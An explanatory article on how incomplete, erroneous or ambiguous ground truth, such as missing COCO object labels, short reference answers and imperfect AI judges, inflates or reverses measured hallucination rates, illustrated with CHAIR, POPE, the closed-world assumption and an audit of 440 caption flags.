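# How incomplete ground truth distorts measured honesty and hallucination rates

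## What does a hallucination rate compare, and how can the comparison go wrong?

A hallucination is a statement by an AI model that is false or that has no support in the model's source material. A hallucination rate is the share of a model's statements, answers or captions that an evaluation counts as hallucinations. To measure it, evaluators compare what the model wrote with a record of what is true, called the ground truth. People usually compiled that record before the model wrote anything, often for another purpose, and they left things out.

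Suppose a photo shows a woman walking a dog past a parked bicycle, and a model captions it in those words. The people who labelled the photo marked the woman and the dog but missed the bicycle, which is half hidden behind a lamppost. A script compares the caption with the labels, finds no bicycle among them and counts a hallucination, even though the bicycle is visible in the photo.

The photo is invented, but gaps of this kind are common. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), annotators rechecked 5,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs whose labels many hallucination tests reuse. The number of labelled bicycles rose from 316 to 381, and the total across all 80 categories rose from 36,781 objects to 51,487. These figures somewhat overstate the problem for captions because they count objects, not photos. A second bicycle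 next to a labelled one makes no difference to a caption that says "bicycle", and a good part of the increase comes from crowded scenes (labelled carrots went from 371 to 2,039). Still, some of the new objects must be the only one of their kind in the picture, and a caption that correctly mentions one of those would be scored as a hallucination under the original labels.

The scoring script in the example follows a real one. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure called CHAIR, which is still in use. The script splits a caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and uses a list of synonyms to map each word to one of COCO's 80 categories, so that "player" becomes "person". It then looks up each category in the record for that image. Two rates come out:

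$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

One of the paper's examples is the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", for a photo with no bench. The caption mentions three objects and one is wrong, so it scores 0.33 on the first measure and 1.00 on the second. The choice of unit matters more as captions get longer. The 2018 captions on the standard test set were single sentences, and between 7.4% and 17.7% of them contained a hallucinated object. Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, ran the official script on Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent open model whose captions averaged 318 words. The script flagged 9.5% of the objects mentioned and 57.8% of the captions.

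Object labels are one of three common kinds of record. They rely on a closed vocabulary, a fixed list of things the evaluation can recognize. For factual questions, the record is usually a reference answer, a short text such as "Paris" that a dataset stores as the correct answer to a question. The grader may be a program that measures word overlap or an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's output. For longer texts, evaluators use a knowledge source, such as Wikipedia or a set of web search results. They break the text into single claims and look for each one in the source.

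Each of these can differ from the truth, and so can the human verdicts that researchers use to check them. For *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 900 model answers. Where a reference answer didn't settle a claim, their annotators consulted Wikipedia and the web, so they were checking one record against another. Two annotators independently labeled 300 of the answers and disagreed on 29, which is good agreement for this sort of work but still leaves roughly one verdict in ten open to dispute.

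### Factual correctness and faithfulness

Factual correctness is agreement with the world. Faithfulness is support by a given source or reference, whether or not that source is complete. Valjakka and colleagues write the difference down precisely. Let $R$ be the reference answers to a question and $c$ any claim in the model's answer. Write $R \models c$ if the reference gives sufficient evidence for the claim, and $R \models \neg c$ if it contradicts the claim. Then an answer is a hallucination

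$$\text{by faithfulness, if for some } c:\quad R \not\models c$$

$$\text{by factual correctness, if for some } c:\quad R \models \neg c \ \text{ or } \ (c \text{ is specific, checkable and false})$$

Suppose the question asks for the capital of France and the reference is "Paris". Both criteria accept "Paris" and reject "Lyon". Both also reject "Paris, founded in 1887", because the added date is false. They differ when a correct answer includes a true addition. A strict reading of faithfulness rejects even "Paris, the capital of France", because the one-word reference contains nothing about capitals. The grade for such an answer depends on whether the grader treats information missing from the reference as if the reference contradicted it.

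The literature has long used "hallucination" both for claims the input doesn't support and for claims that are false. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates intrinsic object hallucinations in captions, which are definitely wrong given the image, from extrinsic ones, which nobody can verify from the image and which may therefore be true. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, define hallucination as inconsistency with either the input or established world knowledge. In their examples, one model describes apples in a picture as peaches, which is unfaithful to the input, and another mistakes the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids, which they class as a factual error.

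Faithfulness is sometimes the right target. If a lawyer asks a model what a contract provides on termination, a correct remark about the general law of termination is a fault in the answer, because the lawyer may mistake it for a clause. The same applies to summaries and to systems that answer from documents the user supplied. In these tasks, the document is by definition a complete reference. Valjakka and colleagues accept this, but they object to benchmarks that are meant to measure factual correctness and instead grade answers by their faithfulness to a reference a few words long.

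Captioning is a faithfulness task with the image as the source, but the script checks captions against the image's labels. It marks the caption with the bicycle as unfaithful because the labels omit the bicycle, even though the caption is faithful to the photo, which is all that matters to its reader.

A model can also decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. Saying "I am not sure" makes no false claim, so it is not a hallucination under the factual criterion, even if it is unhelpful. In some evaluations, "honesty" means accuracy combined with abstention, while in others it means saying what one believes. A model that sincerely repeats a common error counts as honest under the second definition but scores badly under the first.

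### Closed-world and open-world assumptions

In database theory, the step from "not in the record" to "false" is called the closed-world assumption, a term from Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977). Reiter's example is an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If no entry shows that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, one concludes that it doesn't. Formally, whenever a simple positive fact cannot be proved from the database, the rule adds the negation of that fact.

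The alternative is the open-world assumption, under which anything the database neither proves nor refutes is unknown. Reiter illustrates the difference with a small table of teachers and students. There are four teachers, a, b, c and d, and the table shows a and b teaching student B. If we ask who does not teach B, the answer is c and d under the closed-world assumption. It is empty under the open-world assumption, because the table doesn't state that anybody does *not* teach B.

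The closed reading is practical because false statements about almost any subject far outnumber true ones. Nobody could write down all the false ones, so it is natural to store what is true and treat the rest as false. But Reiter wrote that this convention "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". Annotators hired to mark objects in photographs lack that knowledge, whereas an airline more or less has it because it decides which flights exist.

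Hallucination tests still presume that an object without a label is absent. POPE, a benchmark that asks models whether an object is in a COCO image, draws its "no" questions from categories without a label in that image. The justification is that COCO's annotators covered all 80 categories in every image. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) re-examined the images and found people in the background and behind glass, chairs hidden behind a tennis player, and a sliver of carrot in some coleslaw, where POPE's official answer was "no".

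Imielinski (1999), in a review of Reiter's paper, described the closed-world and open-world assumptions as equally reasonable ways of interpreting a database. The closed-world assumption is more convenient for scoring a model. An evaluation under the open-world assumption needs a third verdict, "cannot tell", and somebody then has to investigate those items or leave them out of the rate. Scoring with only two verdicts avoids this extra work but relies on the closed-world assumption, whether or not the evaluation's designers argued for it.

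### Defects of a record

Missing entries are the most familiar defect, and the most frequent one in image labels. Penquitt and colleagues compared old and new COCO labels and counted 16,219 missing objects, 7,736 with badly placed boxes and 254 with the wrong category. The count of missing objects depends heavily on what qualifies as an omission. It drops to 2,685 if it includes only objects that are at least 40 pixels tall and whose category received at least 80% of the annotators' votes. Experts who reviewed 600 of the images estimated that even the new labels miss about 6% of the visible objects.

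A record can also contain errors. Neuhaus and Hein found a mouse and keyboard labelled "laptop", parsley labelled "broccoli", and a kite, carried over someone's shoulder, labelled "umbrella". A caption that makes the same mistake is counted as correct. A wrong reference answer often has the opposite effect, making right answers look like hallucinations.

Other entries are ambiguous enough that reasonable people would fill them in differently. COCO's annotators were inconsistent about whether a teddy bear is a bear and whether a motorcycle is a motorized bicycle, and Neuhaus and Hein dropped such cases from their corrected benchmark. Rohrbach and colleagues had earlier met the same problem with tables. COCO has a category for dining tables, but people writing captions also say "table" for coffee tables and side tables. Rohrbach and colleagues therefore counted an object as present if it appeared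 in either the labels or the human-written captions for the same image. Using only one of these sources gave higher hallucination rates, which they judged to be incorrect in practice.

Ambiguous information can make the closed-world assumption produce contradictions, a problem Reiter described in general terms. If a database establishes only that a or b has some property, it proves neither case separately, so the assumption adds that both lack the property, which contradicts the database. An annotator faces much the same problem when they can tell that a vehicle is a car or a van, but not which. Penquitt and colleagues avoid this by asking at least 11 people about each object and storing the distribution of their votes instead of a single category.

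Reference answers also go out of date. The contents of a photograph don't change, but champions lose titles and ministers leave office. Scoring against an outdated answer counts the current officeholder's name as a hallucination and the predecessor's as correct.

Finally, some things are outside the vocabulary, so even careful labelling with the list will miss them. *unMORE* (2025) describes another relabelling of the same 5,000 COCO images that added 197 categories, including broom, radio and coin. The effect of missing categories depends on the scoring rule. CHAIR skips words it cannot map to a category, so a model can mention a broom that isn't there without penalty. A grader that requires support for every claim rejects any claim its source's vocabulary doesn't cover, including true ones.

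Mistakes in the comparison itself are a separate problem, and they can distort a score even when the record is perfect. Wang and Lai found that the official CHAIR script counted an orange cat as the fruit, the word "seated" as a chair, and the "vessel" in "vessel sink" as a boat, errors that extra labelling of the photographs would not have prevented.

### False alarms and missed fabrications

Any defect can make an individual verdict wrong in one of two ways. A false alarm is a true statement that the evaluation counts as a hallucination, and a missed fabrication is a false statement that it does not count as one. The "person" and "Paris" examples below come from Neuhaus and Hein and from Valjakka and colleagues; the others are invented.

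| Output and record | False alarm | Missed fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Image caption, checked against object labels | The caption mentions a person behind glass. The person is there, but the annotators overlooked them. | The caption mentions a broom that is not there. "Broom" is not in the vocabulary, so the script skips it. |
| Short answer, checked against the reference "Paris" | "Paris, the capital of France" fails, because the reference does not contain the added phrase. | "Paris, founded in 1887" passes, because the grader only looks for the word "Paris". |
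| Biography, checked against an encyclopedia article | The text correctly names the subject's school. The article leaves it out. | The text has the subject still running an institute she left last year. The article has the same outdated line. |

The two errors push a rate in opposite directions, so a plausible total is no evidence that the individual verdicts are right.

False alarms are also easier to find than missed fabrications. Finding false alarms only requires checking the items that the evaluation flagged, and there may be only a few hundred. Missed fabrications could be anywhere in the remaining output. Wang and Lai searched for them in captions of 500 images from AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, by having an AI judge check whether each noun named something in the image. Counting a noun as hallucinated only if two separate passes agreed, they found 312 cases in the unmodified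 model's captions. AMBER's script could not have caught 153 of these because the words were outside its official vocabulary. The search, which also covered captions from two modified versions of the model, took 9,403 judgments per pass.

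## When do missing labels only shift a rate, and when do they reverse a ranking?

Suppose that a share $h$ of a model's statements is false. The evaluation flags a true statement with probability $a$ (a false alarm) and overlooks a false one with probability $b$ (a missed fabrication). Its flags then fall on two groups: the false statements it catches, which make up $h(1-b)$ of all statements, and the true ones it flags by mistake, which make up $(1-h)a$. The observed rate $r$ is their sum:

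$$r = h(1-b) + (1-h)a = a + (1-a-b)\,h$$

Epidemiologists have long used this relation for screening tests, which also miss some ill people and flag some healthy ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. Its example is a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so $b$ = 0.3 and $a$ = 0.1. The two errors cancel when $h = a/(a+b)$, here 25%. The judge overstates the hallucination rate when $h$ is below that point and understates it when $h$ is above. A true rate of 5% measures as 13%, and a true rate of 50% measures as 40%. Solving the formula for $h$ recovers the true rate if someone has measured $a$ and $b$.

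### Equal errors

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for two models, the constant $a$ drops out of the comparison:

$$r_A - r_B = (1-a-b)(h_A - h_B)$$

With the judge above, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 6. The ranking stays correct as long as $a + b$ is below 1. At exactly 1, the evaluation flags true and false statements equally often, so its scores are uninformative. Above 1, it flags true statements more often than false ones, which reverses the ranking, though few people would keep using such a poor grader. Equal errors also make real differences harder to detect. Telling a 6-point gap from chance takes nearly three times as many statements as a 10-point gap, if the random scatter stays about the same.

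*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves a similar result for classifiers with any number of classes. If wrong labels are spread evenly, the measured error is a linear function of the true error, so the model with the lowest measured error also has the lowest true error. The result still holds if some items have noisier labels than others, provided the noise is unrelated to where the model is accurate. Crowded photographs probably violate that condition, since annotators and models both have trouble with them.

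*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), a study of AI judges that compare successive versions of software agents, shows that a judge can be equally reliable for both versions on every task and still rank them in the wrong order. On average, the judge's errors cancel on tasks where both versions succeed or both fail, so the judged gap depends only on the tasks where they differ. Suppose a new version gains 10 tasks out of 100 and loses 6, a true improvement of 4 points. If $1-a-b$ is 0.4 on the tasks it gained and 0.9 on the tasks it lost, the judge adds 4 points for the gains and subtracts 5.4 for the losses, so the improvement looks like a decline of 1.4 points.

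### Unequal errors

In the next example, the false-alarm rate differs between the models. Model A is terse and sticks to what the record is likely to contain. Model B is detailed and makes half as many false statements as Model A, but much of what it correctly mentions is missing from the record. For simplicity, the evaluation catches every false statement ($b$ = 0).

| Per 1,000 statements | Model A (terse) | Model B (detailed) |
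|---|---|---|
| False statements | 100 | 50 |
| True statements | 900 | 950 |
| False alarms | 18 (2% of the true ones) | 114 (12% of the true ones) |
| Observed hallucination rate | 11.8% | 16.4% |

The better model looks worse. How far apart the error rates must be for this to happen follows from splitting the observed gap in two:

$$r_B - r_A = (1-a_A-b_A)(h_B-h_A) + \delta$$

$$\delta = (1-h_B)(a_B-a_A) - h_B(b_B-b_A)$$

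The first term is the true gap, shrunk as before. The second, $\delta$, comes entirely from the difference in error rates. The order reverses when $\delta$ has the opposite sign to the first term and is larger in magnitude. In the example, the first term is −4.9 points and $\delta$ is +9.5, which puts B 4.6 points behind. B would have lost its lead once its false-alarm rate passed about 7.2%. If the models' true rates were only one point apart, a difference of about one point in their false-alarm rates would reverse the order.

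*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind with AI judges that marked exam answers right or wrong. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of two judges put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, since $1-a-b$ was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma, against 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. The judges were much better on the mathematics questions, but the two models were only 0.3 points apart there, and the judges still put Gemma 4.6 and 3.8 points behind.

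A grader with a good overall score can still make more errors under some conditions than others. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, using six different prompts. The automatic scorer reached an F1 of 0.916, a combined measure of how many fabrications it caught and how many of its flags were right, where 1 is perfect. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38 responses) under one prompt to 33.3% (7 of 21) under another, though these counts are too small to rule out chance. Better evidence comes from 300 matched cases. According to the scorer, telling a model that the user trusts its knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt. A separate language-model rater put the increase at 2.3 points, which could be zero. None of the three comparisons that Crayton checked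 with both raters changed sign, so here unequal errors exaggerated an effect without reversing it.

Labeling errors can also affect models almost equally. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether titles that models recommended were in a given catalog. The judge's mistakes moved the measured hallucination rate by 4.1 points for Claude and by 3.9 points, in the same direction, for three other models. The judge's error rate varied more by catalog, from 2.3% on the film collection MovieLens to 21.8% on Amazon. Under those conditions, ranking models on one catalog is fairly safe, but concluding that models hallucinate more on Amazon than on MovieLens is riskier.

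### Why one model gets more false alarms than another

Missing labels can affect some models more than others, most obviously because models differ in how much detail they give. Annotators and encyclopedia editors record what is prominent, so a model that also describes the background makes more true statements that are missing from the record. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a caption benchmark designed to account for this. A claim that is missing from the human reference counts as a hallucination only if a judge checks it against the image and finds it false. The benchmark also counts the facts a caption leaves out, because otherwise a short, cautious caption would score better than it should.

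Differences in wording and habits can also distort comparisons between models. A script that relies on a synonym list misses synonyms that aren't on it, and some models use these more often than others. AI judges can also react to an agent's habits. Li compared two customer-service agents whose success a database could confirm. One judge reversed a nine-point gap between them because it penalized a procedural habit that didn't affect the official result.

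The third reason is that some models give correct answers that the record lacks, which penalizes the strongest models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model's answers as the standard for grading the others. Each judge scored more accurate models too low because it marked their correct answers as mistakes wherever its own were wrong. It also inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from its own family, because it accepted errors it shared with them. In the formula, the better models had a higher $a$ and the weaker ones a higher $b$.

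But a stronger model can also benefit from evaluation errors. In Li's coding data, judges accepted failed patches more often when a more capable agent had written them, even after controlling for the task, presumably because its failures look more like solutions. Evaluators therefore have to measure these errors separately for each model to know whether they hurt or help the stronger one.

### Scores that count whole responses

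Length causes trouble even when the false-alarm rate per statement is identical. Many evaluations report the share of captions or answers with at least one hallucination. If each true mention has an independent chance $a$ of triggering a false alarm, a flawless response with $n$ mentions gets flagged with probability

$$1-(1-a)^n$$

With $a$ = 1%, that is 8% for a caption with 8 mentions and 26% for one with 30. Two models that never make anything up would differ by 18 points because one writes more.

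The effect can also reverse a ranking. If the terse model hallucinates in 1% of its mentions and both models keep the same 1% false-alarm rate, about 15% of the terse model's captions are flagged, far fewer than the 26% for the detailed model, which invents nothing. These figures treat false alarms as independent, which overstates the effect somewhat because gaps in a record tend to cluster. If false alarms always came in pairs, the detailed model's 30-mention caption would have 15 chances of a false alarm instead of 30, and its rate would be 14% instead of 26%.

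This applies directly to CHAIR's rate per caption. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) uses the now-standard setup of asking models to describe 500 images in detail and counting whole captions. The rate per object avoids the compounding, but not the extra false alarms from mentioning obscure things.

### The floor under very good models

As $h$ approaches 0, $r$ approaches $a$, whatever $b$ is. A model that never says anything false still gets a measured hallucination rate of $a$, so a very good model's score depends mostly on the record.

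If $a$ = 4% and $b$ = 0, a model that halves its true rate $h$ from 2% to 1% lowers its observed rate from 5.92% to 4.96%, so a 50% improvement appears as 16%. False alarms make up two thirds of the flags before the improvement and four fifths afterwards. The model could have obtained nearly the same score without becoming more truthful, by keeping closer to what the record contains. With $h$ still at 2%, lowering $a$ from 4% to 3% gives an observed rate of 4.94%.

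This floor has already appeared in ordinary accuracy tests. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked parts of 15 older benchmarks on which models were close to perfect. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every one that at least one model got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the recorded failures came from wrong answer keys or defective questions. About 5% of the items in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were faulty, and the best models at the time scored around 95%. The models still made real errors, however. On most of the cleaned benchmarks no model reached 100%, and several failed to work out what "it" referred to in a simple sentence.

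Newer and harder tests have the same problem. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. When OpenAI audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks, an automated pipeline flagged 27.4% of them as broken, a larger share than the best models still failed.

Building a benchmark from images that existing models get wrong can concentrate bad labels in it, as Guo (2026) shows in *Hard or Mislabeled?*. In the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photos for image classification, 11.1% of the labels were wrong, but the share was 61% among photos that all 66 tested classifiers got wrong. Among the ImageNet photos in one such benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, 51% of the best model's recorded errors were on photos with no correct accepted answer. Adding the correct answers raised that model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. The model had also been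 getting credit for matching wrong labels, so when Guo stopped accepting those labels as well and left out photos that show none of ImageNet's categories, accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%.

### An early demonstration with image labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) showed in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* that label errors can change which model looks best. They searched ten widely used image, text and audio test sets with an algorithm that flagged items where a trained model's predictions conflicted with the label. Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of them in the two largest sets, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. About half of the flagged labels were wrong by this test, which gave an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten sets. The rate for ImageNet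 was 5.8%, or 2,916 photos, but a later expert check of photos the algorithm had not flagged suggested it was closer to 20%.

They then compared 34 image classifiers. Correcting the whole ImageNet test set left the ranking essentially unchanged. The ranking reversed only on the 1,428 photos where the workers had agreed on a different label. On those photos, the large model NASNet fell from 1st place under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to 1st. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that the larger models had learned the annotators' systematic mistakes and were marked correct for repeating them. The choice of photos may also explain part of the reversal, since the selection algorithm relied on predictions from ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18.

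These photos made up only 2.9% of the full test set, too few to outweigh the larger models' lead on the rest. To see when that would change, the researchers removed correctly labelled photos at random. Once the mislabelled share reached about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 under the corrected labels, though ResNet-50 still led under the original ones.

Later corrections have had very different effects on rankings. On the ImageNet photos in ImageNet-Hard, where almost a third of the items had no correct answer, Guo's strict correction reversed the order of only 3 or 4 in every 100 pairs of models, and no top-ten model moved by more than two places. On POPE, the yes/no benchmark built on COCO's labels, Neuhaus and Hein's correction moved some of the top-ranked models to the bottom.

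## How many of the hallucinations counted in image captions are real?

In one detailed check, between an eighth and a quarter of the counted hallucinations were real. Wang and Lai started with 440 hallucinations that the official CHAIR script counted in a recent model's descriptions of 500 photographs. They removed the flags that came from plain misreadings of the text, and an AI judge compared the rest with the photos. Two separate passes agreed the object was absent in 58 cases, and at least one pass found it absent in 99. In most of the other cases, the flagged word didn't refer to the supposed object.

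Researchers still rely on CHAIR to decide whether a new method works. *VIGOR* (2026) presents a method for reducing hallucinations and reports CHAIR scores at two caption lengths. It also reports results on AMBER, whose measures include a version of CHAIR.

### How CHAIR reaches a verdict

For each photo, CHAIR compares two lists of categories. The first, $M$, contains the COCO categories that the script finds in the model's caption. Two-word names get special treatment, so that a "hot dog" doesn't count as a dog. The second list is the truth. Rohrbach and colleagues built it from the categories that COCO's annotators outlined in the photo, $L$, and the categories named in the captions that people wrote for it, $C$. The script reads those human captions in the same way as the model's. A category counts as hallucinated if it is in the first list and in neither source of the second:

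$$H = M \setminus (L \cup C)$$

COCO's annotators correctly don't outline coffee tables as dining tables, so the human captions matter for objects like these. If at least one caption writer mentions "a table", the category enters $C$ and a model can mention it without penalty. Otherwise, the model's correct mention is wrongly counted as a hallucination. Caption writers also often left out objects that the annotators had outlined.

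Rohrbach and colleagues got higher rates with only one of the two sources, which follows from the formula because dropping a source can never shorten $H$. Adding a third source could therefore lower the rate again. Even with both sources, all but one of the 2018 models "hallucinated" the dining table more often than any other object. Rohrbach and colleagues attributed this to word patterns the models had learned, because "sitting" and "top" often preceded the word. Some of those tables may also have been real but missing from both sources.

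Human raters also scored captions that five models wrote for 500 images. Adding CHAIR to CIDEr, a standard caption score, raised the correlation with these ratings from 0.28 to 0.32. CHAIR therefore captures something people care about, but the correlation doesn't show how often CHAIR is right about a particular object.

The calculation can go wrong in three ways. $M$ can contain a category that the caption doesn't refer to, as when the script reads "orange cat" as a mention of fruit, and $L \cup C$ can lack an object that is plainly in the photo. Both errors cause false alarms. Words outside the 80 categories never reach $M$, so the script misses any fabricated objects they name. Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, point out that the synonym list also hides errors within the vocabulary. It treats "duck" and "goose" as synonyms of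 "bird", so the script accepts a caption that mentions a duck when the photo shows a goose.

Some misreadings cancel out because the script also processes the human captions. If a caption writer also wrote "orange cat", the script adds the fruit to the list of true objects and doesn't count the model's "orange" as a hallucination. Misreadings don't cancel out this way when a model tends to use words the caption writers didn't.

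### An audit of 440 flags

Wang and Lai asked Qwen3-VL-8B to describe 500 COCO photos in detail. The official script counted 440 hallucinations, at most one per category per photo.

They first applied a set of rules to the text alone, which removed 127 flags. Of these, 80 were for orange as a color and 44 were for words that weren't nouns, including 22 cases of "seated" and 11 of "tied". The official script reduces words to a base form, so "seated" becomes "seat", which its synonym list treats as a chair, and "tied" becomes the "tie" that people wear. In 2 cases the caption said the object wasn't there, and 1 case fitted none of the rules.

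The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 judged the remaining 313 by looking at the photos. It judged each one twice, in opposite orders, without knowing which version of the captioning system had produced it or what the COCO labels were.

| Outcome | Flags | Share of 440 |
|---|---|---|
| Text rules removed the flag | 127 | 29% |
| The word means something else in the sentence | 114 | 26% |
| Object absent in both passes | 58 | 13% |
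| Object absent in one pass only | 41 | 9% |
| Borderline case of the category | 41 | 9% |
| Object present in the photo | 33 | 8% |
| Unclear, or the passes disagreed in another way | 26 | 6% |

Misread words explain 241 of the 440 flags, or 55%. One of the 114 cases that only the judge caught is "vessel sink", which the script counts as a boat. Wang and Lai treat the present and borderline objects as annotation misses, which account for 74 flags, or 17%. For this model, perfect labels would therefore have removed far fewer false alarms than a perfect reading of the captions.

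The missing labels are still too common to ignore. The script accepted 1,212 objects in these captions as real. If the 33 that the judge found in the photos were real too, the record lacked 2.7% of the real objects the model mentioned, or 5.8% with the borderline cases included. As the previous section showed, false-alarm rates of a few percent can dominate the score of a very good model.

The effect on the per-caption rate is much larger. The official script flagged a hallucination in 57.8% of the captions, and the text rules alone reduced this to 46.0%. Only 54 of the 500 captions, or 10.8%, mentioned an object that both passes judged absent.

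The judge's two passes gave the same verdict on 81.8% of the items. Wang and Lai also included 35 control objects that the COCO labels listed as present. The judge marked two of these absent in a single pass, but none in both. With so few controls, a true error rate as high as 8% could still have produced no errors in both passes. None of the controls was an object known to be absent, so they test only whether the judge misses objects, not how often it marks absent ones as present. In a smaller check on AMBER images, a single judge marked as present 4 of the 20 words that the official annotation listed as absent, and Wang and Lai warn that that judge's hallucination counts may therefore be too low.

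A second AI model, Claude Sonnet, rechecked 60 of the items. It judged the object absent in 17 of the 20 items that both earlier passes had marked absent, in none of the 20 they had marked present or borderline, and in 3 of the remaining 20, where the word had another meaning or the earlier passes disagreed. Both judges are Anthropic models, so they may make some of the same mistakes. Wang and Lai also had an interest in the result, because their paper's method for reducing hallucinations looks better under the stricter count.

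The official figure would be too high even if every object that the judge called present, borderline or unclear was in fact absent, along with every object on which its passes disagreed. The total would then be 199, or 45% of the flags, because the other 241 rest on misread words. Verdicts about misread words depend mostly on the sentence and are easier to get right. When Opus read the sentences behind all 232 flags that the rules had removed across several test runs, it disputed only 4 of the removals, all involving the phrase "orange fruit" in descriptions of one image.

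The 58 confirmed cases don't cover everything the model could have made up, because the judge didn't check words outside COCO's categories. The judge also determined only that "vessel sink" didn't refer to a boat, so the caption was still wrong if the photo had no such sink.

### Caption length and wording

The same text rules barely change the score of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model that many papers on caption hallucinations use. Wang and Lai ran four models on the same 500 photos:

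| Model | Words per caption | Official flags | Removed by text rules | Captions flagged, official | Captions flagged, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 92 | 431 | 9 (2%) | 50.0% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 156 | 214 | 51 (24%) | 34.4% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 318 | 440 | 127 (29%) | 57.8% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 332 | 491 | 140 (29%) | 58.0% | 46.4% |

According to the official script, LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinates in fewer of its captions than Qwen3-VL-8B or Qwen3.5-9B. Removing the words the script misread reverses both comparisons. This is a real example of the unequal false-alarm rates described in the previous section, which here favored the older model.

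Longer captions offer more chances for a misreading, but length explains only part of the difference. Qwen3-VL-8B writes about 3.5 times as many words as LLaVA-1.5-7B but has 14 times as many flags of this kind, or about 8 per 10,000 words against 2. The rest comes from vocabulary. "Orange" as a color caused 80 false alarms for Qwen3-VL-8B and 2 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The newer models also often describe people as "seated" and things as "tied". The synonym list worked tolerably on the one-sentence captions of 2018 but works badly on this style of writing.

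The rest of LLaVA's flags may still be wrong despite its low number, because the rules catch only a few patterns and nobody in this audit compared its captions with the photos. In *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024) generated LLaVA-1.5 captions for 500 random COCO images, checked the flagged ones against the photos by hand and found that over 55% of the flagged hallucinations were unjustified. Some were misreadings that Wang and Lai's text rules would miss, such as "bowl" in "toilet bowl" or a "passenger" seat counted as a person. Others were real things that the reference left out, such as a laptop's keyboard, a small traffic light or the table under the main objects.

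The 55% may be somewhat high for CHAIR as Rohrbach and colleagues designed it. Feng and colleagues illustrate the missing objects with a truth list drawn from the human captions. If their scoring also left out the object labels, it would have produced extra false alarms.

### Does more detail mean more hallucination?

Feng and colleagues were trying to settle a dispute about whether asking a model for more detail makes it less truthful. Earlier studies had found that hallucinations cluster towards the end of long captions, which suggests that it does. Rohrbach and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2018, when hallucinated objects appeared on average as the sixth word of a nine-word sentence, but they found no obvious link between a model's average caption length and its hallucination rate.

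Incomplete ground truth may also explain part of the apparent decline in accuracy towards the end of a caption. Feng and colleagues found that models tend to describe smaller objects later in the caption, and annotators and caption writers are more likely to skip small objects. The false-alarm rate would then rise towards the end even if the model remained equally accurate throughout.

Part of the late clustering may still be real. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 wrote that there were "several" people in a photo and then gave the number as five. When the researchers hid the earlier text, it answered four. A model that relies on its own previous words can build on its mistakes, and better ground truth won't prevent that. Feng and colleagues don't estimate how much of the clustering each explanation accounts for.

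### Better readers with the same record

Since misread words cause so many false alarms, one remedy is to have a language model read the caption. Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) do this in *THRONE*, while keeping COCO's labels. For each caption and each of the 80 categories, they ask small text-only models whether the caption implies that the object is in the image. This can avoid counting customers as people in the photo when a display is "for customers", or counting a "toilet seat" as a chair. Three models each answer three differently worded versions of the question, and the benchmark uses a verdict only if all nine answers agree. For most of the captioning models they tested, this rule excluded 2% to 4% of the verdicts.

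THRONE also measures recall, the share of labelled categories that a caption mentions. CHAIR doesn't, so a model could get a perfect CHAIR score by correctly naming one object in one photo and answering "a natural scene" for all the rest.

To compare the two methods, Kaul and colleagues checked 165 captions from 11 models by hand. They estimated that CHAIR gets 8.8% of its verdicts wrong and THRONE 4.3%. CHAIR's 8.8% isn't directly comparable to the 55% from Feng and colleagues, because it is a share of all verdicts, including the many objects that CHAIR correctly accepts, while the 55% is a share of flags only. If a quarter of the objects get flagged, which is about what Wang and Lai's counts imply for LLaVA-1.5-7B, up to 35% of CHAIR's flags could be wrong. The people in this check also did the language models' task of reading the caption, so an object missing from the labels wouldn't count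 as an error.

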